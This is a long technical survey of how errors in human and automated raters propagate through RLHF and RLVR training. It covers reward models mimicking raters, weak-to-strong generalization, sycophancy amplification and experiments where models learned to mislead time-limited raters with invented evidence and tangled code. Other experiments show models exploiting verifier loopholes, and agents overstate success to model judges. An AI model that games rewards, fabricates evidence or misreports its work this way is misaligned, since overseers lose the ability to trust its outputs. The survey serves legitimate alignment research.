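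The direct translator and the human simulator would fit even perfect labels equally well, and training might favor the human simulator because it is simpler. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and imagine inhabitants who see only the number of live cells in each large block. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every object the inhabitants have a word for, while a human simulator needs only their rough ideas of how the objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the direct translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the human simulator's grows more slowly.

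Developers could try to tell the reporters apart by looking for odd statistics in their answers. Suppose some action raises the chance of a safe-looking diamond to 50%, almost always through tampering, but people consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely. The human simulator then gives each about a 25% chance and almost never reports both, because either one would explain the picture. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. Developers could penalise such patterns, but the researchers also describe a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until they pass the check.

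The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another remedy, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward without becoming more accurate by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

An ordinary reward model is trained to do the same thing as the human simulator, since its loss measures only how well it predicts the rater. If the rater has a partial view, the model converges on predicting the apparent return. A reward model built on a capable language model may well contain information about whether an output is correct, but using that information makes its predictions worse where the raters ignored it.

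### When a strong learner drops its supervisor's errors

Learners do not always copy the mistakes in their labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of the large model, the student, on those labels and a second copy on correct labels to see what the large model could achieve. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the second copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the performance gap between the supervisor and the second copy.

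The researchers tried this on 22 sets of language tasks, on chess puzzles and on the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward model. The students consistently outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when an extra term in the loss encouraged confident predictions. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model already represents the task well, so the labels only need to bring out abilities it already has.

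The results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the setting closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They also warned that their experiment may understate how likely future models are to copy human mistakes. A large model may have no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human mistakes easier to copy.

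Theory supports part of the optimistic result. For some kinds of prediction, one can bound the student's error by

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. The student improves on the supervisor by failing to fit the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) notes that such analyses often assume that the student is able to represent the true answer. Without an assumption of this kind, the student might be failing to fit the truth instead of the mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that much of this theory does not guarantee that practical, gradient-based training would produce the improvement.

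Something also has to prevent the student from fitting the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that existing theories assume the student has greater representational capacity than its supervisor, is regularised more heavily or differently, or stops training before it has absorbed the errors. Training a flexible reward model for a long time on many labels may remove the last two protections.

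Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate the effect exactly for squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. In the main case, the supervisor's error divides into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. Let A be the error that the student would have even with correct labels. Then

student's error = A + inherited part,
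gain over the supervisor = filtered part − A.

In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if A were 2 and the supervisor's error split into parts of 1 and 4. The student's error would be 3 (2 + 1) if it inherited the smaller part and 6 (2 + 4) if it inherited the larger. The supervisor's accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the student will do better or worse.

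The student mostly filters out random errors. But a language model can represent errors that correlate with answer length or a confident tone, so the student learns them. A stronger student may learn more of these errors, since it can represent more of the raters' habits. The formulas don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is nonlinear, but the same problem seems likely to arise there.

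Adding raters runs into a similar limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a panel of J automated raters whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, ten automated raters reduce the variance to 0.37, and adding more can't bring it below 0.3. Their scores can't reveal the shared error either. If every rater overrates an output by 2, the scores are the same as if the output were 2 better. Disagreement among the raters measures only the errors they don't share, so a fault that they all miss produces no disagreement.

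Li and Cai prove a comparable result about students. They construct two situations in which the supervisors, the student and all the student's predictions are identical, and only the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Developers cannot determine which situation they are in from any amount of unlabelled data, but they can from some correct labels. This is another reason to pay for a few raters who see the whole output.

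### What optimisation does with a small advantage

Even a reward model with only a slight bias can cause trouble once a policy trains on its scores. In the standard theory, developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL(policy, base policy).

The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model before this stage of training. A larger λ weakens this penalty, so λ measures the optimisation pressure. The exact solution gives each output a share proportional to

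base share × e^(λ × reward).

Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula makes the effect of λ easy to see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the base policy's outputs are correct, 10% are subtly wrong and 30% are plainly wrong, and that the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 0 respectively.

| Pressure λ | Correct | Subtly wrong | Plainly wrong | Average learned reward |
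|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 72% | 15% | 13% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 69% | 31% | 0.2% | 1.06 |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | under 0.1% | 1.18 |

Weak pressure mainly removes plainly wrong outputs, so the share of correct outputs rises, peaking at about 76% when λ is 2.3. By then few plainly wrong outputs remain, and subtly wrong ones start to displace correct ones, outnumbering them when λ exceeds about 9. The average learned reward rises throughout, so developers who watched only that number would see what looked like steady progress.

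A reward advantage of 0.2 is small. If the rewards are on the scale of the raters' log-odds, it means raters prefer the subtly wrong output in 55% of comparisons. The earlier rater, who had time to check 40 of the 200 steps and liked good writing, picked the flawed solution 56% of the time.

The penalty for leaving the base policy offers little protection here. The base policy already produces subtly wrong outputs one time in ten, so the trained policy does not have to move far to produce them nearly every time. At λ = 20, the trained policy has a KL divergence of 1.8 from the base policy, and a policy that produced only subtly wrong outputs would have a divergence of just ln 10, or about 2.3.

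### The covariance theorem

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, gives a general rule for such changes. The paper is about sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but its first theorem holds for any feature of an output that one can express as a bounded number g. Let r be the learned reward and Z the average of e^(λr) over the base policy's outputs. Under the trained policy, the average of g is the base average of g·e^(λr) divided by Z. Subtracting the base average of g gives

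change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(λr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base policy's outputs. Training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature goes together with a high value of e^(λr).

If g is 1 for outputs with some fault and 0 for all others, and p is the fault's share under the base policy, the change becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(λr) among outputs with the fault, and m₀ is the average among the rest. For the subtly wrong outputs in the illustration at λ = 1, m₁ is 3.32, m₀ is 2.15 and Z is 2.26. Their share rises by 0.09 × 1.17 / 2.26, or 4.7 percentage points, from 10% to about 15%.

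The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the base policy almost never has the fault, but strong pressure can still make the fault common. If only 1% of the base outputs were subtly wrong and 60% were still correct, the subtly wrong ones would overtake the correct ones when λ reached about 20 instead of 9. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper, also treats RLHF as exponential reweighting. It finds that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and aligned, but can amplify the error when the learned reward is misaligned with true quality.

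Under weak pressure, e^(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the change is approximately λ times the covariance of g with the reward. A fault then spreads if outputs with it receive higher rewards on average than outputs without it. Under stronger pressure, the highest rewards count for more than the average, and the direction of the change can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the reversal favours truthful answers, but a reversal can also favour faults.

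Suppose correct outputs always score 1, while subtly wrong ones score 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The subtly wrong outputs average only 0.3, and weak training makes them rarer relative to correct ones, but training with λ above 0.93 makes them more common. So a developer could test the reward model on a collection of known faults, find a low average score, and still end up with a policy that often produces them.

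### Picking the best of several samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. They draw N outputs from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the output's reward quantile, the share of base outputs that score no higher than it does. The proof assumes that two outputs never tie for the highest score.

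In the three-class illustration, best-of-N picks a subtly wrong output whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 19% with two samples, 34% with four, and 81% with 16. The theorem also gives 19% for two samples if ties within each class are broken at random. The subtly wrong outputs then have an average quantile of 0.95, so the covariance is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.045. Adding twice the covariance to the base share of 10% gives 19%.

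Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. It would pick the subtly wrong outputs just as often if they scored 0.001 higher than correct ones instead of 0.2 higher. Under the exponential formula, a lead of 0.001 would barely change the ratio of subtly wrong to correct outputs, even at λ = 20. A tiny but consistent bias is therefore more dangerous under best-of-N. Noise that varies between outputs would weaken this effect, because it would sometimes give a correct output the highest score.

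Afrin and Shihab show that if the automated raters' errors follow a bell curve and average to zero, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·ln N) on average, where N is the number of samples and v is the variance of the error in the mean score. For the panel of ten, with v = 0.37, this limit is 1.4 with 16 samples and 2.0 with 256. A larger panel helps only a little, since v can't fall below 0.3. The limit grows slowly with N, but it assumes that the outputs are sampled from a fixed policy, or that the errors keep meeting the same conditions throughout an adaptive search. A policy trained on the scores could violate those conditions by learning where the errors are.

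### The labels that create the advantage

Shapira and colleagues trace a reward advantage back to the raters by looking at mixed pairs, which compare an answer that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, B equals the average learned reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive B therefore means weak optimisation will increase agreement.

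Raters could prefer agreement whichever side of a debate the user takes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side would still teach the reward model to favour agreement. The statistic applies equally well to other faults, such as subtle errors, where it measures how strongly raters prefer a flawed output to a correct one.

How often raters prefer the agreeing answer is a poor substitute for B. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obsequious that they win only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, because the rare losses are so lopsided. Weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Once λ exceeds about 0.1, though, the policy drops the obsequious answers and keeps the mildly agreeable ones, and agreement rises above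 its base rate. At almost any realistic optimisation pressure, developers who relied on the sign of B would expect agreement to fall when it would rise.

B can also mislead when the labels don't fit Bradley-Terry, as in Xing's loops of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They prove that a large enough B is still reliable. If all the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, the reward gap is at least

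B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average misfit of two percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees that the learned reward favours agreement on average.

The researchers suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may find such an answer more supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's false belief and think the answer is correct. The second reason should apply most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on such labels produces more sycophantic policies than training on labels from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

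### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on questions from several factual benchmarks. Some prompts added a hesitant suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

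The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. The share was similar for all three models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Training with such reward models would therefore often reward a system for agreeing with a user's misconception.

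The two instructions may also have produced different styles of answer, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The researchers acknowledge this and say they did not control for length. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as their example that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

They then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is a fairly weak test, because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

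The experiments do not test whether the reward gap comes from the raters. That would require estimating B from the original labels and checking whether it predicts which prompts have a gap. Some of the reward models' preference for agreement could also have other causes, such as poor generalisation to prompts unlike those in their training data.

### A penalty that needs a detector

If developers can detect a fault, they can subtract a penalty c from the reward of every output that has it. This multiplies the exponential weight of those outputs by e^(−λc). To keep the fault at its base rate, the penalty has to make the reduced average e^(−λc)·m₁ equal to m₀, which gives

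c = (1/λ) ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. It also scores best on the original objective, so it gives up as little as possible of what RLHF was meant to achieve.

In the three-class illustration at λ = 5, a penalty of 0.28 on subtly wrong outputs returns their share from 31% to 10% and raises the share of correct outputs from 69% to almost 90%. At λ = 20, a penalty of 0.22 is enough to return their share to 10%. Their original advantage was 0.2, so a modest penalty on these outputs alone reverses nearly all of the effect of the label errors.

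It is hard to apply the penalty to the right outputs. For sycophancy, developers have to recognise both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. An automated rater may be able to do this on factual questions, but the researchers warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They did not test their own penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. For subtly wrong outputs in general, a reliable detector would have to find the faults that the raters missed, and developers who had one could use it to correct the labels. Penalising a visible substitute, such as a polished style, would also lower the scores of correct, well-written outputs.

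### When raters simply cannot see the fault

Raters' inability to see an error doesn't by itself make subtly wrong outputs more common relative to correct ones. The illustration assumed that raters slightly preferred the subtly wrong outputs. If they instead can't tell the difference, both kinds of output score 1.0 and get equal exponential weights, so the ratio of correct to subtly wrong outputs stays at 6 to 1 for every λ. Best-of-N also keeps this ratio if it breaks ties at random.

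The subtly wrong share of all outputs still rises, from 10% to 14%, because the plainly wrong ones disappear. This is an increase under the covariance theorem, which compares subtly wrong outputs with all other outputs, including plainly wrong ones. Researchers have to compare the frequency of a hidden fault with that of correct outputs to find out whether training favours the fault.

A constant ratio of correct to subtly wrong outputs is reassuring only if the base policy is usually right. On a harder task, 5% of its outputs might be correct, 20% subtly wrong and 75% plainly wrong. If correct and subtly wrong outputs earn equal rewards, strong optimisation removes the plainly wrong ones and leaves a policy that is subtly wrong 80% of the time. Raters would approve nearly everything it produced, and four in five approvals would be false positives, even though neither the raters nor the reward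 model preferred subtly wrong outputs to correct ones.

Subtly wrong outputs become more common relative to correct ones only if they earn higher reward. The difference could come from a taste for polish, as in the earlier examples, or from a penalty that falls more heavily on correct outputs. If developers penalize length and correct solutions need enough extra steps to lose 0.1 of reward, the ratio of subtly wrong to correct outputs rises by a factor of e², or 7.4, at λ = 20. In the first illustration, this would raise the share of subtly wrong outputs to 55% even though raters saw no difference in quality.

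Practical training need not follow the exponential formula, so how often the policy already produces each kind of output can also matter. A basic policy-gradient method reinforces outputs as the policy samples them. If each kind of output counts as a single option, this method raises an option's log-weight in proportion to its frequency times its advantage over the average reward. When two options have equal rewards above the average, the more common one therefore becomes more common relative to the other. This would favor correct outputs on the easier task, but on the harder task it would push their share below the 20% that the formula predicts. Experiments with automated checkers that have known blind spots can separate these effects, since researchers can count the correct and subtly wrong outputs that such a checker approves.

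## What experiments with human and automated raters show

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained language models on imperfect rewards and asked people with limited time to judge the results. Every question had a known correct answer, so the researchers could count how many wrong answers the raters approved. The models had about 7 billion parameters and newer systems have long surpassed them, but the study measured real people's judgments. Other researchers later found problems in its training code.

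### Judging answers in three or ten minutes

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had raters judge the model's answers from before and after training. Raters didn't know which version had written an answer and earned more for correct verdicts.

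The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For reading questions, they used one reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and another fitted to people's judgments of arguments about such questions. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

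| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approved, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate therefore rose because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not because there were more of them. The raters also tried just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on both versions' arguments and spending slightly longer on the trained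 model's programs (558 seconds, against 540).

Both the trained and untrained versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics that the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. On programming problems, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the untrained model's, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to find.

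These raters did worse than the earlier model of a rater who checks 40 steps at random. A program that passes 26.8% of the official tests would pass three tests drawn at random only about 2% of the time. But the raters' own tests were nearly all simple, so they repeatedly missed the same kinds of case. Training on the two simplest official tests rewarded the policy only for getting the simple cases right.

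The false positive rate could have risen even if training didn't favour subtly wrong programs over correct ones. The programming reward gave both the same score, so by the exponential formula both should have become more common, but correct programs barely did. Perhaps the model already solved some problems reliably and almost never solved the others. Training would then change little on the problems it already solved, and on the others it could only replace plainly wrong programs with subtly wrong ones.

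### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found that the training code gave the reading model fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged the shortened one insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. In the critics' reruns, the trained model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

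They then corrected the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompt therefore affected the original result too.

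Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other reading setting. They looked only briefly at programming, where the code had shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged denser programs, which are harder to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback.

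*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning outside the largest companies, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They stand by their claim. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

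The reply brings the reading experiment close to the theory of partial observation. A reward model that can't see the passage has to give an invented quotation the same score as a real one if the two read equally well. A policy that can't find the answer can then raise its score only by arguing better. The outcome resembles deceptive inflation, except that the comparison is with the untrained model instead of the best policy. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the policy can usually read the material it is answering questions about.

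This objection applies less to the measurements of the raters. They had the whole passage but only three minutes, and they approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. They had played no part in the model's training, yet arguments that had earned a high score from a reward model also persuaded them.

### Errors that researchers build in

With automated raters, researchers can choose the errors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the verdicts of an automated rater, usually a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to teach two small models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect rater and added one kind of error at a time.

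| What the automated rater gets wrong | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

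The percentages come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the same training reaches 85.6% accuracy with a perfect automated rater.

A model can learn to avoid a format that gets no reward and then keep improving. Approving wrong answers does more lasting damage. When the automated rater accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the average for the same question, so once nearly every output gets a reward of 1, the model has little left to learn from.

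The keywords "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly. The model rewarded for using "python" began writing code for the sum, then made up the code's output. The automated rater approved these answers, and training gradually destroyed the model's ability to do the sums. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can occur even if the false positive rate is very low when training starts.

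The drop in accuracy was predictable from how far above average the outputs with a trigger scored, multiplied by how often the untrained model produced them. This product is the covariance between the trigger and the reward, so the finding agrees with the covariance theorem for weak optimisation. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because its advantage was too small.

The pattern of rater errors can matter more than their rate. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides only halted progress, even though it produced a higher error rate. A likely reason is that when near misses on both sides are accepted, the right answer is still the safest number to aim for. If near misses are accepted only when they are too high, a model that makes small mistakes does better by aiming slightly too high.

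Real automated raters have errors of this kind. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that grade mathematics answers. One of them tolerated an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every such answer when the right answer was smaller. Its false positive rate on all off-by-one answers was 16%, which doesn't show where the errors are. Xin didn't train any models with this program.

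The experiments also partly support the earlier arithmetic on random error. If an automated rater accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the theory predicts that the speed of learning is multiplied by 1 − a − b. When a and b both equal the flip rate η, this is the earlier factor of 1 − 2η. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with 40% of questions flipped scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. A different model collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict.

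### Checking only the end of an answer

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested an automated rater that works like a person who skips to the end. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the rater checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but ended correctly, so the model could pass by copying it.

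Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the automated rater would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the rater accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

The exponential formula does not predict this, since both kinds of accepted answer earned the same reward. Moya and colleagues derive a different rule for training that moves a model's parameters in small steps. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probability of producing a correct answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer. Each gradient records how that log-probability responds to a small change in each parameter. The wrong share then grows exactly when

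(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and, for fixed gradients, increases with q, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors.

If the model treats each kind of answer as a single option with its own parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The wrong share then grows only if it is already above one half, which is the earlier rule that the more common of two equally rewarded options gains. In a small simulation where different answers shared parameters, the wrong share grew from 30%. Correctness rose and then fell in that run, fell throughout when the wrong share started at 50%, and rose throughout when it started at 10%. A real language model also shares parameters among all its answers,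 so a habit like copying the hint can spread from one prompt to the next.

The language model experiment shows how strongly training can amplify a fault. It does not show how often a model would find one by itself, because the researchers put the shortcut into every prompt and, before reinforcement learning began, gave the model examples of wrong answers that pass.

They also prove that nobody could detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would have been the same if every accepted answer had been right. Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and adjust training so that the errors found become less likely while overall acceptance keeps rising at the same rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The second result is encouraging for developers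 who can pay for only a few fully informed labels, though the errors here were probably easy to generalise from, since so many came from copying a hint.

### Weak tests that did little harm

The strongest counter-evidence comes from naturally occurring errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all the tests for their task. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and an otherwise identical set on about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data.

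The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the models trained on those tests had a pass rate on new tasks only 0.20 points lower than the models trained on the extra tests. The upper limit of the estimated difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both sets of models improved on their starting model, and two other model families showed the same pattern.

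Many of the suspect approvals also turned out to be correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed because the tests were flawed. That still leaves many buggy programs that earned a reward, so the small loss on new tasks needs another explanation.

A weak test makes the same mistake on the same wrong program every time, so its errors are not random. But a wrong program that passes on one task is usually no use on the next, so these errors don't give the model a general trick like writing "python", which worked on every sum. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and the share of wrong approvals didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. This suggests that training preserved mistakes the models already made instead of teaching them to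 look for gaps in the tests.

Developers can find these gaps before training with little effort. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count tracked where wrong approvals later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method needs a better set of tests to compare with, which developers don't have for outputs that only people can judge.

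Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short programs, with at most 800 training steps. A more capable model might find a trick that works across tasks, and Zhang makes no claim about that. Wen and colleagues also saw no great change in how often programs were correct, but the wrong ones became harder for people to recognise. The same may have happened in Zhang's study, which measured only whether programs worked.

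### When the automated rater is a model

Many tasks have no tests, so developers often use a language model as the automated rater. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well 27 such models judge agents that operate a computer. Their benchmark contains 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, and some recordings are 100 steps long. Three people judged each recording independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. Each automated rater received the agent's written reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots, and judged whether the agent had completed its task.

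The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each model's errors. Overall, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Because 57% of the recordings show failures, the ratio would be only about 1.3 to 1 if the models were as likely to approve a failure as to reject a success.

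On 284 especially hard recordings, most of which had divided the human judges, the best model judged 69.7% correctly. Rejecting every recording would have scored 70%, because 70% of them were failures. Some cheaper models approved nearly everything. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, accepted 98.5% of the hard failures.

When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots shown to automated raters from one to sixteen, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. The theory of partial observation suggests showing raters more of what happened, but the text mattered more than the number of screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. So the raters relied mainly on the agent's own account, and an agent that wrongly announced success could often convince them.

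In Xing's terms, this looks like a default in favour of whatever the agent claims, combined with a low attention multiplier on the screenshots. The comparison is approximate because Xing's formula describes choices between two outputs. A limited view may also contribute, since sixteen screenshots are a small portion of a 100-step recording and the decisive mistake may have happened earlier. Failed runs were much longer than successful ones, and the researchers say that length itself makes a recording harder to judge.

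Giving the models more time to think helped the weakest but made almost no difference to the strongest, so lack of time was not the main problem either. A majority vote of the top three models was only about one point more accurate than the best model alone, because the three tended to fail on the same recordings. Afrin and Shihab's variance formula describes this limit for raters who share errors. At least one model was right on 99% of the recordings, but a vote can't identify which one.

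These figures describe fixed recordings, so they don't show what an agent would learn if these models supplied its reward. But an agent that earns approval by announcing success has an obvious shortcut that would work on almost any task. That makes the shortcut more like the word "python" than like a gap in a single set of tests.

### How far automated raters can stand in for people

An automated rater can reproduce human errors fairly well if researchers first observe how people check the work and then copy their method. The best direct evidence comes from the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, who compared their automated rater with human raters. The automated rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. People's verdicts had a lower correlation, 0.49, with whether a program was really correct. Programs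 trained to satisfy the automated rater also fooled people more often.

Automated raters that nobody has matched to human raters can fail in ways that no person would. Gupta and Joshi describe language models that approved an answer consisting only of a colon. In one training experiment, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, half the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the rater approved. These experiments confirm that training exploits a rater's systematic errors, but they are a poor guide to which errors people make.

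An error built into an automated rater also stays the same throughout training, whereas a person who saw the same empty answer or false claim of success a hundred times would probably grow suspicious. The theory of partial observation makes the same simplification by holding the rater's beliefs fixed. Experiments with unchanging automated raters may therefore overstate the damage from crude tricks that people would soon notice. They are more informative about faults that people would keep missing.

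Automated raters can also become less accurate as the models they judge improve. In one set of measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated rater without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Saunders and colleagues similarly observed that people found fewer faults in stronger models' answers. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low for either kind of rater once the model improves.

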